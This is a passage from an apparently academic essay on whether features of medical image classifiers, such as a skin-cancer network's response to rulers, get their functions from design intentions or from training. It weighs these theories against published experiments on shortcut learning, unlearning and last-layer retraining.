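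This is a stronger objection to design plans than to intentions. A designer who botches the plan may still have wanted every tumour found, and we can judge the program by what she wanted. The written purpose of a medical device has a similar weakness, because the manufacturer writes it. Suppose a company discovers that its classifier responds to rulers and changes the instructions to exclude photographs containing them. The classifier now comes closer to its stated purpose, although its weights haven't changed. The exclusion would be a reasonable warning for a clinic that can photograph lesions without rulers, but a poor excuse for the fault if most of the company's customers can't.

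Simion and Kelp derive an AI's obligations from its functions. According to Choi's summary in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, they hold that an AI is obliged to complete a task if that task is either its etiological function or its design function. A skin-cancer classifier could therefore be obliged both to match labels, because of its training, and to find melanoma, because of its design. These obligations conflict whenever a picture has the wrong label.

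### Parts that nobody designed

In *Do opaque algorithms have functions?*, Hurshman (2024) argues that designers' intentions give no functions to the parts of an opaque neural network. As *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* summarises the argument, engineers' intentions could give a component a function only if the engineers had certain beliefs about how it works, and they lack those beliefs.

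*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes a theory in which an artifact's identity involves both what it is designed to do and an operational principle, the rules by which its parts work together to do it. An aeroplane's designers know that the wings produce lift and the tail keeps the aircraft steady. The designers of a skin-cancer classifier know how networks work in general, but they usually don't know which feature responds to a ragged border and which to a ruler.

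Hurshman's argument doesn't apply to every part of the classifier. The engineers added the readout themselves and know what it does, so even by a strict standard their intentions can give it a function. But they have no belief about the particular feature that responds to rulers.

The engineers might have a general intention that every feature, whatever it turns out to respond to, should help find melanoma. At most, this would give every feature the same function of somehow helping. It can't explain why one has the function of detecting ragged borders and another the function of detecting rulers. The engineers certainly hope that the features will help, and for Neander hope can be enough if the designer also selects the thing for that purpose. But the engineers select the training procedure, not the features.

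The engineers may also discover the feature later, test the classifier without it, and keep it because the classifier finds more melanomas with it. Hurshman's objection then no longer applies, because they have a belief about what the feature does and have kept the feature for that reason. The feature can gain a function this way without any change to the weights, just as a shoe can become a hammer without being altered. A selected-effect theorist can also accept this case, because the engineers kept the feature for its effect. Intention-based and selected-effect accounts differ mainly when the engineers don't know about the feature.

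### The minerals in Roman concrete

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* tries to show that ignorance doesn't matter. It defines a system's "deployment function" as what people design, deploy or use the system to do, and a component's deployment function as whatever the component does that contributes to the system's function. A component's function therefore depends on both what people intend the whole system to do and how the system works.

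The abstract's example is ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater. Certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these plates, but they wanted concrete that would last in the sea, and the minerals helped it last. According to the abstract, the minerals therefore had the function of forming the plates. Similarly, a ruler feature might have a function in a melanoma detector even if the engineers don't know the feature exists.

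The example does not rule out a selected-effect account. If Roman builders kept using the recipe because their harbours lasted, then the plates helped to explain why people kept making concrete with those minerals. A selected-effect theorist could say that this history of success gave the minerals their function. The first pier built with the recipe is a better test. Its minerals had no such history, but it seems natural to say that they were already doing what the concrete needed. The deployment account allows this, but a selected-effect account doesn't, at least until someone builds a second pier because the first one lasted.

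According to the abstract, a theory of function that can explain what a network's states represent must allow for malfunction, which a bare causal role doesn't, allow for misrepresentation, and be explanatorily relevant. The abstract accepts that selected-effect functions meet the first two requirements but argues that deployment functions do better on the third. Researchers look inside networks to predict failures, reduce harmful behaviour and build models that serve people better. They mostly want to know how a part contributes to the tasks people use the model for now, which may differ from the role the part acquired in training.

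That fairly describes why a hospital would want someone to examine its classifier. The hospital cares about melanomas, and a feature that lowered the training loss by predicting a careless doctor's labels would be useless to it. But failures are also when training history matters most, for example in choosing how to repair the response to ink. People's current purposes explain why that response is a problem, but not why the classifier has it.

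### One feature in three clinics

The two-cue network is a test case for the deployment account. It has one feature for the lesion's appearance and another for rulers. Suppose a clinic considers a missed melanoma as bad as three unnecessary biopsies. It should then order a biopsy whenever the estimated probability of cancer, *p*, is above 25%, because 3*p* is then greater than 1 − *p*. A ruler beside a benign-looking mole raises the estimate from 3% to 31%, so the ruler feature can change whether the clinic orders a biopsy.

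Suppose three clinics use the same network. Each photographs 1,000 moles, half of them malignant, and the lesion feature classifies 90% of them correctly at every clinic. The clinics differ only in when they use rulers. The table compares the network with a version in which the ruler feature adds nothing to the score. The weighted error total counts each missed melanoma as three and each false alarm as one.

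| Where the clinic puts rulers | With the ruler feature | Without it | Cost with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside 80% of malignant and 20% of benign moles | 10 missed, 140 false alarms | 50 missed, 50 false alarms | 170 / 200 |
| Beside every mole | 0 missed, 500 false alarms | 50 missed, 50 false alarms | 500 / 200 |
| Never | 50 missed, 50 false alarms | 50 missed, 50 false alarms | 200 / 200 |

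At the first clinic, which has the same habits as the training hospital, the ruler feature helps find 40 more melanomas and causes 90 more false alarms. By the clinic's standard, that is an improvement. The feature contributes to finding melanoma by detecting rulers, so on the deployment account, detecting rulers is its function. At the second clinic, the feature is harmful overall because every patient gets a biopsy. At the third, it changes no decisions.

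The ruler feature's function therefore depends on where the model is used and on the threshold for ordering a biopsy. If a doctor at the first clinic changed her threshold to 50%, the lesion feature would decide every case, and the ruler feature would no longer affect who got a biopsy.

Whether this is a defect depends partly on what we expect of functions. The functions of ordinary tools vary with their surroundings. According to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, two artifacts designed to do the same thing can even be different kinds of artifact if they operate in social contexts with different expectations, norms and standards. But that idea is of little help here, because all three clinics want the same thing from the classifier and judge it the same way. They differ only in how they take photographs.

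The feature can also lose its function without any change in anyone's intentions for the classifier. This happens if a new photographer at the first clinic starts putting a ruler beside every mole. And if the same network handles pictures from two of the clinics, the feature can have the function and lack it at the same time. A defender can reply that it has the function *for* one clinic and not for the other, much as a key can open one door and not the next. That reply is consistent, but it makes a part's function seem to be only its present usefulness, and the deployment account was meant to be stronger than that.

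### Dennett's coin detector

Dennett's essay *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987) describes a device whose function changes when it is moved to another country. The device, which he calls a "two-bitser", detects quarters in a vending machine built in the United States. A quarter puts the detector in a certain internal state, and it accepts the coin. A metal slug of the right size and weight puts it in the same state, and we call that an error because the machine's job is to accept quarters.

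Panama's quarter-balboa coins are so similar to US quarters that the detector responds to both in the same way. Suppose someone in Panama chooses the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas. The same detector now has a different job. The state that used to mean "US quarter" now means "quarter-balboa", so accepting a tourist's US quarter is a mistake. Dennett adds that if the machine had reached Panama by accident, its responses to local coins would have acquired the new meaning only once people recognised that the machine was useful and put it to work.

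So it needn't be a defect that function changes with place. But the example supports the deployment account better for whole devices than for their parts. The machine's function changes because people in Panama choose it for a new job, whereas nobody at the clinic that measures every mole chooses the ruler feature for anything.

In a closer comparison, the machine stays in the United States, and a nearby arcade starts selling tokens of the same size and weight as a quarter. The machine accepts many tokens, but its detector still has the same job, which the tokens have made harder. By the same reasoning, a change in how a clinic takes photographs shouldn't by itself give the ruler feature a function or take one away.

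The move to Panama could have a real equivalent. If a company noticed that the ruler feature was reliable and used it to find archived photographs in which moles could be measured, the feature's function there would be to detect rulers. Responding to a ruler would then not be an error, whether or not the mole beside it was malignant.

Dennett used the coin detector to argue that the states of living things get their meaning in much the same way as the machine's, with natural selection in place of the people who choose the machine. His conclusion doesn't favour intention over selection. If he is right, it would be odd to insist that only intention or only selection can give a feature in a network a function, but it would still be unclear which to follow when they disagree.

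### Is a harmful shortcut a malfunction?

If a part has a function only while it contributes to what the system is for, the ruler feature has no function at the clinic that measures every mole, so it can't be malfunctioning there. But by that reasoning, a snapped watch spring isn't malfunctioning either, since it no longer helps the watch keep time. The abstract on deployment functions avoids this result by saying that a part malfunctions when it fails to make its "characteristic" contribution.

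It is easy to say what a watch spring characteristically does, because most springs of the same type work. It is much harder to say this for the ruler feature. Every copy of the network has the same weights, so the feature responds to rulers in the same way in all of them. If most copies are in clinics that measure only the worrying moles, the feature's characteristic contribution is to help find melanoma, and it fails to do so in a clinic that measures every mole. If most copies are in clinics that measure every mole, the feature has no helpful contribution to fail at. Whether the feature is failing in one clinic would then depend on how photographers work in all the others.

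A better approach is to ask what conditions are normal. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, point out that a thing doesn't violate a norm merely because it isn't fulfilling its function. A car's GPS should guide people to their destinations, but one that nobody installs doesn't violate a norm by failing to do so. A thing ought to fulfil its function when it is functioning normally in normal conditions.

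The normal conditions for a function acquired in training are presumably those in which training strengthened the feature, at a hospital where rulers accompanied worrying moles. The clinic that measures every mole is therefore abnormal. The normal conditions for a function derived from intentions are the ones the makers had in mind, so if they sell the classifier for general use without mentioning rulers in the instructions, that clinic is normal. This may be the most useful difference between the two kinds of function, because it determines whether the clinic or the makers must adapt. On the first view, the clinic is using the feature outside the conditions it is suited to, while on the second, the makers have supplied a classifier that fails at its job.

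Neither view makes it natural to say that the feature itself has broken, because it responds to rulers at the new clinic exactly as it did at the old one. We could call it broken if we described its function as indicating that a dermatologist was worried about the mole, since a ruler no longer indicates that at the new clinic. But the Roman concrete example supports describing a function as what something directly does. In the abstract, the minerals' function is forming plates, not keeping harbours standing, and the equivalent for the ruler feature is detecting rulers.

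The classifier can fail without any broken part, just as a clock can run fast because its maker cut the wrong number of teeth on a wheel. Replacing that wheel with an identical one wouldn't help. A harmful shortcut is more like this mistake than like a broken part. It is bad design of the sort that Simion and Kelp describe, except that the designers didn't know what they had designed.

This also limits what intentions can add. Even the deployment account, which is the most generous to designers, gives the ruler feature the function of detecting rulers, not cancer. The selected-effect account gives it the same function. But under the selected-effect account, detecting rulers is supposed to help predict the labels, while under the deployment account it is supposed to help find melanoma.

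### Functions without the right history

Because the two accounts differ about what a part serves, a part can also have a function on one account and none on the other. The hospital-sensitive features in Zech's pneumonia networks are probably an example. To the extent that training rewarded them for predicting Mount Sinai's looser labels, they have an acquired function but no deployment function, because predicting loose labels doesn't help anybody find pneumonia.

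Moleanalyzer-pro's response to surgical ink could be an example of the reverse. If the response is only a by-product of detecting blue-white veils, and no training picture contained ink, then training didn't select it. But the response might still help the classifier find more melanomas in a clinic where surgeons mark the lesions they most suspect. Under the deployment account, the feature would then have the function of detecting ink, although nobody intended it to.

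If that is right, intentions can give a feature a function that training did not. But this case also shows why someone might reject the account, because a response that happens to help looks more like luck than function. Suppose a programmer makes two mistakes that happen to cancel out. The second mistake contributes to the program's correct answers, so the deployment account seems to give it the function of correcting the first. Most people would rather say that the program works by accident.

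The account could exclude lucky accidents by requiring that somebody keep the part because they know about its contribution. The ink response would then acquire its function only when the makers discovered that it helped and decided to leave it in. But this requires the beliefs that Hurshman says engineers lack, and the reply to Hurshman was supposed to avoid relying on them. The requirement would also exclude the minerals in Roman concrete, unless the builders' satisfaction with the concrete as a whole was enough.

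Even the benefit of the ink depends on what people want from the classifier. A response to the surgeon's marks may help a clinic that wants to find as many melanomas as possible, but if a doctor wants a second opinion that doesn't depend on her own, the same response defeats that purpose. Two clinics could both say they want the classifier to "detect melanoma" and still give the feature different functions.

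### Whose intention counts?

So far the classifier's makers and users have wanted roughly the same thing, but their aims can differ. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) notes that some theories base an artifact's function on its designers' intentions, and others on its users' practices and goals. On the deployment account, designing, deploying and using a classifier can each give it a function, so a single classifier can have several functions, and a feature can serve one while undermining another.

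A developer might sell a skin-cancer classifier as an independent second opinion, while a clinic uses it to decide which patients a dermatologist should see first. The ruler feature may be useful to the clinic, because a nurse who measured a mole was probably worried about it, and that is a good reason to see the patient soon. For the developer's purpose, the feature is a flaw, because it makes the classifier's opinion depend partly on the nurse's. The hospital-sensitive features could likewise become useful if an administrator used a pneumonia network to predict what radiologists would write in their reports, since reporting habits differ between hospitals.

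*The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), which treats law as a kind of artifact, describes the legal philosopher Kenneth Ehrenberg's distinction between a "design function" and a "use function". People usually identify a thing's proper function, the end that explains why it exists, with its design function. But even they accept that use can change what a thing is over time, so that its use function becomes its proper function. Aspirin, which its makers sold for pain, is now also a standard drug for preventing blood clots. One clinic's habit of using a classifier to sort its waiting list isn't enough for such a change, but if most clinics did this for years, sorting might replace the developer's original purpose as the classifier's proper function.

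Device law separates makers' intentions from users' intentions. In the United States, doctors can generally use a lawfully sold device for something its label doesn't mention. Under a 2021 amendment to the FDA's rules, a company's knowledge of such use isn't enough by itself to show that the company intends it. A clinic can therefore have its own purpose for a classifier without changing what the developer is legally responsible for. The regulator neither builds nor uses the classifier. When it approves a device, it approves a purpose that the manufacturer proposed. Its decision limits what the company may sell the classifier for, but doesn't give the classifier a new purpose.

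Kelp and Simion suggest judging an AI separately on each of its functions. J. Adam Carter objects that YouTube's recommender system could fulfil its function of keeping people watching while spreading conspiracy theories, and would still be trustworthy on their account. Kelp and Simion reply that it would be trustworthy *when it comes to keeping people watching*. A skin-cancer classifier could likewise be good at sorting a waiting list and bad at giving a second opinion.

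This removes the contradiction, but a patient with a harmless mole still needs to know whether the classifier made a mistake. It is sensible to judge that by what her doctor used the score for. If the doctor took a 31% estimate as an independent judgement of the mole and ordered a biopsy, then the ruler caused a mistake, even if the same score would have been a good reason to see the patient early. This standard depends on the doctor's intention, which may differ from the designer's.

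The deployment account's broad notion of use is harder to accept when the users are experimenters. Winkler and colleagues used Moleanalyzer-pro to find out whether ink would mislead it. If any use can give a system a function, then during their test the software had the function of revealing its own weaknesses, and its response to ink served that function very well. It would be strange to conclude that the response served a function in Heidelberg while doing harm in every clinic that bought the product. Counting only the uses in which somebody acts on the classifier's answer about a patient would avoid this conclusion. But the same restriction, applied to animals, would also exclude the aim of the researchers who built the wolf-or-husky classifier to rely on snow, since they never meant anyone to act on its answers about wolves.

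## Which experiments can tell intended from acquired function?

Every account of function depends partly on facts about the classifier, which experiments can test, though they can't show whose intentions count. A selected-effect theorist needs to know why training strengthened the response to rulers, while someone who derives functions from use needs to know what that response now contributes to finding melanoma. An experiment that establishes one of these facts often doesn't help establish the other.

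| What researchers want to know | What they do | What they can learn | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the classifier relies on now | Add or remove the correlate | Whether it changes the answer | Why the classifier responds to it |
| | Test on pictures from other sources | Whether performance holds up | What caused any drop |
| | Draw a heatmap | Which areas affected the answer | What in those areas mattered |
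| | Generate altered pictures that change the answer | Which visible properties affect the answer | Why they do, and the effect of rare properties |
| Why training produced the reliance | Change the training pictures and retrain | Whether the correlation produces the response | Whether an existing network got its response the same way |
| What else the classifier has learned | Retrain only the readout | Whether the features carry information about the target | How much the original readout used it |

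### What does the classifier rely on now?

The most direct way to find out whether a classifier relies on rulers is to add one to a picture, as the Heidelberg group did with scale bars. If the edit changes nothing else, any change in the score is due to the ruler. But this only works for cues that someone already suspects and knows how to edit. It is much harder to add an irregular pigment pattern to a mole without changing anything else about it.

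Researchers can run an external test without suspecting a particular shortcut, but the test can miss any shortcut that also works at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues warned of this for sex and beam direction in their COVID-19 study. DeGrave's dissertation, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), which includes that study, reports that networks trained on one X-ray collection to recognise either cue could also recognise it in the other, with AUCs above 0.94, and that in both collections men were more likely than women to have COVID-19.

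Heatmaps can reveal an unsuspected cue, but they locate it without identifying it. If the whole mole lights up, the classifier may be responding to its colour, texture or border. In *More than skin deep* (2024), a news article from the University of Washington's Allen School, the computer scientist Su-In Lee explains that this makes heatmaps a poor fit for dermatology, where the relevant signs overlap. LIME has the same limitation.

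A heatmap also explains a model's answer for only one image. According to DeGrave, several groups trained COVID-19 detectors on badly confounded data, checked them with heatmaps of only one to three X-rays, and reported no shortcuts.

Comparing many heatmaps can help tell intended from acquired function. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* describes earlier work by the same team on classifiers that detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The team compared heatmaps for the disease with heatmaps for sex and race, and found that the classifiers used demographic cues that people could not see in the scans.

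However, rulers can go unnoticed even in a large set of heatmaps. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the ISIC 2019 skin pictures and grouped the melanoma pictures by how similar their heatmaps were. Pictures with a black circle around the lesion formed a group, but pictures with rulers were scattered, probably because rulers can lie anywhere in the frame. The ruler pictures formed a group when the researchers instead compared which internal states had contributed to each answer.

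### An audit of five skin-cancer classifiers

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues looked for cues without deciding in advance what they might be. They used counterfactual pictures, which are real pictures altered so that a classifier gives a different answer. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the final version as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

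The study covered five classifiers. DeepDerm is a reproduction of the 2017 network by Esteva and colleagues, trained on the same pictures. ModelDerm is an academic classifier, and regulators approved a later version for use in Europe. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are phone apps. The fifth is a reduced version of the model that won a 2020 melanoma competition.

For each classifier, the researchers trained a generator, a network that alters pictures. The altered pictures had to receive a requested score from the classifier and be classified as real by a second network, which was trained to tell generated pictures from real ones. The generator also had to roughly restore the original from the altered picture, which discouraged needless changes.

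An earlier version of this method required generated pictures to resemble real pictures with the requested score, which could introduce irrelevant changes. For example, if most of the pictures a classifier labeled malignant came from one camera, the generator might copy that camera's look even if it didn't affect the classifier's output. DeGrave and colleagues required generated pictures only to resemble real pictures in general.

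The generators produced a "benign" and a "malignant" version of each picture. Without knowing which was which, two dermatologists judged which version looked more like melanoma and recorded the differences, at first in their own words and later with the help of a list compiled from those descriptions. The final analysis used 100 dermoscopic pictures and 92 ordinary clinical photographs for each classifier, and the dermatologists gave thousands of responses.

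#### What the classifiers used

All five classifiers used recognised signs of melanoma. In most pairs, the dermatologists noticed a difference in how dark the lesion was, and darker lesions usually got higher scores. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic pictures, which it was not trained on. More colours in a lesion also tended to raise the score. In dermoscopic pictures, DeepDerm and both apps responded to irregular pigment networks.

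Some classifiers, especially the competition one, responded to a blue-white veil. This makes it more plausible that surgical ink could raise a score by resembling a veil, though it doesn't show that ink did so in Moleanalyzer-pro.

The classifiers also responded to the skin around the lesion. Pinker skin lowered DeepDerm's score and raised Scanoma's. Hair usually counted towards "benign" in dermoscopic pictures, but sometimes towards "malignant" in clinical ones. Visible skin grooves lowered the scores of Scanoma and ModelDerm. Darker surrounding skin raised all five classifiers' scores in clinical pictures, most noticeably for the competition classifier, whose training pictures showed only light skin. The researchers could not tell whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone or lighting.

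To check the pinkness results without a generator, DeGrave and colleagues changed the tint of all 20,260 ISIC pictures in their test collection. The scores moved in the same directions as before. The largest change was a 0.17 drop in DeepDerm's score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Some of these cues are hard to classify as relevant or spurious. Brown spots around a mole can be a sign of sun exposure, a risk factor for melanoma, but no established guideline for diagnosing melanoma includes them. The audit can show that the spots affect a classifier's answer, but not whether the classifier should use them.

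DeepDerm is the closest available substitute for the network in the ruler story. DeGrave and colleagues do not describe rulers among its influential cues, but this is weak evidence that it ignores them. If about 1% of ISIC images contain rulers, a sample of 100 would include about one, and the researchers acknowledge that their method reveals little about rare features. DeepDerm's weights are public, so anyone can test it on the same moles with and without a ruler. Its original training data are not public, so it is much harder to trace the source of any response to rulers.

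### Why did training produce the reliance?

A response to pink skin, like Moleanalyzer-pro's response to ink, could be a learned shortcut or a by-product of detecting something else. Two networks with these different histories could have matching outputs for each picture, so no test of present behaviour is certain to distinguish them.

The direct test is to change the correlation in the training pictures, keep everything else the same and train again. If the new network no longer responds to the correlate, training had probably rewarded the original network for using the correlation. If the response remains, it may be a by-product of another feature or left over from earlier training. Zech and colleagues did this kind of experiment by moving pneumonia cases from one hospital to the other.

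DeGrave describes a less controlled example. The researchers trained one group of COVID-19 detectors on positive and negative X-rays from the same region of Spain, but taken at different times and not always at the same hospitals. They then trained new detectors on positive and negative X-rays from the same hospitals and period. The new dataset was about a twentieth of the size, yet the external AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.80. A smaller dataset would normally make a network worse, so the improvement suggests that differences between the sources had made the earlier detectors more likely to use shortcuts.

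Removing a single correlate can give a misleading result. The same researchers cropped each X-ray to the central 75% to remove the text markers, then trained new networks. Performance on external data did not improve, even though swapping markers had changed the earlier detectors' outputs. The new networks had probably found other shortcuts. Because the overall AUC may stay the same when markers are removed, researchers would need to test the response to markers directly to find out whether training had selected it.

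Retraining can also help locate where a shortcut forms. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compares the effects of training on clean and skewed data, layer by layer. Earlier layers contributed mostly by encoding the correlate, and later ones by losing information about the target. No single layer was responsible, so it may be a simplification to talk about "the ruler feature" as if it were one part with one history.

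Even a clear result is direct evidence only about the new network. We have to infer that the original network acquired its response the same way. This inference is safer if several networks trained from different random starting points behave alike.

#### Commercial classifiers

Outsiders can rarely retrain a commercial classifier. DeGrave and colleagues obtained the two phone apps' networks by unpacking the installation files, but the companies had not published their training methods. ModelDerm's developers declined to share the weights of their latest version because they planned to commercialise it. Moleanalyzer-pro's network and training pictures are proprietary.

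A company could run the experiment itself, but it would have to pay for the training and keep the complete training set. Pahde and colleagues think full retraining is often infeasible when developers repeatedly test and correct a model. They prefer to adjust the existing network, which may repair the fault without showing how it arose.

### Can the target be present but little used?

A classifier that relies on a shortcut may also have learned to detect the target. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* by replacing a network's last layer and leaving its features unchanged.

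A network trained on Waterbirds, where only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures show a bird against the "wrong" background, reached 74.9% accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background. Training a new readout on a small set of other pictures, with all four combinations equally common, raised that to 92.9%. In a test on photographs of faces, where the target was blond hair and the correlate was gender, the same method raised accuracy on the hardest group from 46.9% to 88.3%.

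The researchers also varied how often the background matched the bird during the original training. They tested each network on ordinary pictures and on birds against plain grey.

| Training pictures with a matching background | Accuracy on the hardest combination | Accuracy on the harder type of bird, against grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

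This experiment provides evidence about history because it varied the correlation in the training pictures. A stronger correlation made the networks rely much more on the background but hardly affected their ability to recognise birds when the background was removed. The researchers kept the original readouts for the test on grey pictures, so the results also show that those readouts could use the bird features.

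These networks had already been trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs, so they may have learned their bird features before they were trained on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained small networks from scratch on pairs of pictures stacked one above the other. The networks had to classify the bottom picture. The top picture, a handwritten 0 or 1, was easy to learn and correlated with the label. When the digit matched the label in every training picture, accuracy on the hardest combination of top and bottom pictures was 0%. A new readout could still identify the bottom picture accurately if it was another digit or an item of clothing, but it was not reliable for cars and trucks, which are harder to learn. When the correlation was 99% or lower, the new readout worked well for all three kinds of bottom picture.

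A new readout can recover information that the old one may not have used. The presence of that information is still good news for someone repairing the classifier.

The repair lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.1% to 94.2%, with each combination weighted by how common it was in the original training pictures. The new classifier was therefore worse at what its first training had rewarded, although it was better at what the researchers wanted. This result clearly separates the two standards, at least for the classifier as a whole.

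### Unlearning rulers and ink

Other researchers have tried to remove the correlate from the features themselves. In *Skin Deep Unlearning*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021) wanted to correct the faults that the Heidelberg group had found. Without access to Moleanalyzer-pro, they created similar faults in their own networks. From a set of ISIC images, they removed those showing benign lesions with ink markings and added many altered copies of those showing malignant lesions with ink markings. They prepared a second set the same way for rulers.

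To make a network unlearn rulers, researchers added a second readout and trained it to detect rulers from the network's features. Training also changes the features to make rulers harder for it to detect, while the main readout continues to learn to detect melanoma. If this works, the features will carry little information about rulers.

They tested the networks on the Heidelberg group's 130 lesions. Without unlearning, ink lowered the AUC from 0.990 to 0.902, and rulers from 0.999 to 0.831. The best unlearning method for each artefact raised the AUC to 0.957 with ink and 0.958 with rulers, and kept it above 0.99 on plain pictures. The AUC was therefore still somewhat lower with the artefacts than without them, and the best method for ink was only the third best for rulers. An earlier group had tried to unlearn seven artefacts at once and concluded that the technique was not ready.

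Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei compared networks trained on the same skewed pictures, with and without unlearning. Their results show how well unlearning works, but not how much of the original response the skew caused. Measuring that would require comparing a network trained on the skewed pictures with one trained on unskewed pictures.

Unlearning also builds the designers' intentions into training. People labelled the rulers and penalized features that reveal them, because they wanted the network to detect melanoma without relying on rulers. This should bring the features' acquired function closer to the intended one.

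### Does retraining give an old feature a new function?

Replacing the readout leaves the features unchanged, as in the wolf classifier. On Dretske's account, a feature can still gain a new function when a new readout connects it to the output. But if the feature already had some influence through the old readout, it would be more natural to say that retraining strengthened a function it already had.

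Garson's account again fits the readout's weights better than the features. Kirichenko and colleagues used a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights towards zero, so connections kept large weights because they helped to classify the balanced pictures, which is a kind of retention.

The background features are the reverse case. If the new readout ignores them, they no longer contribute to identifying birds, so they have no function on the deployment account. A selected-effect theorist can say they still have the function they acquired in the first training, unless she counts only recent selection. The accuracy figures are the same under either description.

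### Looking for the shortcut inside the network

Researchers can also look for the internal states that respond to a correlate. Pahde and colleagues represented "ruler" as a direction in a network's internal states, a particular combination of many units. They ranked pictures by how far the states they produced pointed in that direction. Some of the highest-ranked pictures contained rulers that the existing labels had missed, so counts based on such labels may be too low. These combinations generally identified artefacts better than the best single unit, which is another reason not to expect one self-contained ruler detector.

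Some recent methods automate part of the search. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) looks for features that strongly influence a category but would rarely appear with it in an unbiased collection of images. In a network trained on ImageNet, it found bird feeders for "hummingbird" and graffiti for "freight car". *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses AI agents to sort the features of a chest X-ray model. The agents rate each feature from 0 (clear evidence of a collapsed lung) to 10 (a clearly spurious cue, such as a chest drain).

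Both methods need a standard from outside the network. Someone has to decide what an unbiased collection would contain, or tell the agents that a drain is not evidence of a collapsed lung. The methods can then find features that don't fit the intended function, but they don't discover that function by examining the network.

Finding a feature that responds to a correlate doesn't show that training on medical labels selected the feature, or that it affects the diagnosis. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined an attention head, a component that determines how much the network draws on each part of a picture. On 123 of 200 chest X-rays, this head concentrated on the top-left corner, where hospitals often print text. The network had been trained only on everyday photographs, so X-ray labels can't have selected the response.

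The researchers then trained the network on X-rays, and the number rose from 123 to 125. They suggest that the training may have entrenched the shortcut, but a change of two pictures is too small to support this, especially since the head's average preference for the corner over the lungs weakened.

They also switched off the head in a classifier that had been trained to diagnose X-rays. This changed 4.9% of its answers for X-rays on which the head had concentrated on the corner, and 5.2% for the rest. Switching off two more heads too changed 9.8% and 11.7%. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network must also carry the information about the text, which would hide the effect of removing these heads. But the text may have little effect on the diagnosis. Painting over the text removes it for every part of the network at once, so checking whether the diagnosis then changes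 would help to decide between these explanations. The researchers did paint over the text, but they measured the change in the head's attention instead.

### What no experiment decides

Suppose a company gives researchers its skin-cancer classifier and the complete training collection. The researchers find that adding a ruler to a picture raises the score. When they retrain the network on pictures in which rulers are unrelated to both the label and the look of the mole, adding a ruler no longer has this effect. They also find that a new readout can detect melanoma well without using rulers. The company's records show that its engineers wanted a melanoma detector and knew nothing about the rulers.

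A selected-effect theorist and someone who derives functions from use would still disagree about the clinic that puts a ruler beside every mole. The first would say the original feature has an acquired function there, and the second would say it has no function. But they would agree on what score to expect for each picture, both before and after retraining.

Different results could have changed their minds about this feature. If the response had survived retraining, the selected-effect theorist might have given up the claim that training selected it for detecting rulers. If the records had shown that the engineers wanted to find photographs with rulers, the other theorist would have judged the feature by that purpose. But neither would have had to give up their theory of function, because both theories fit all of these results.
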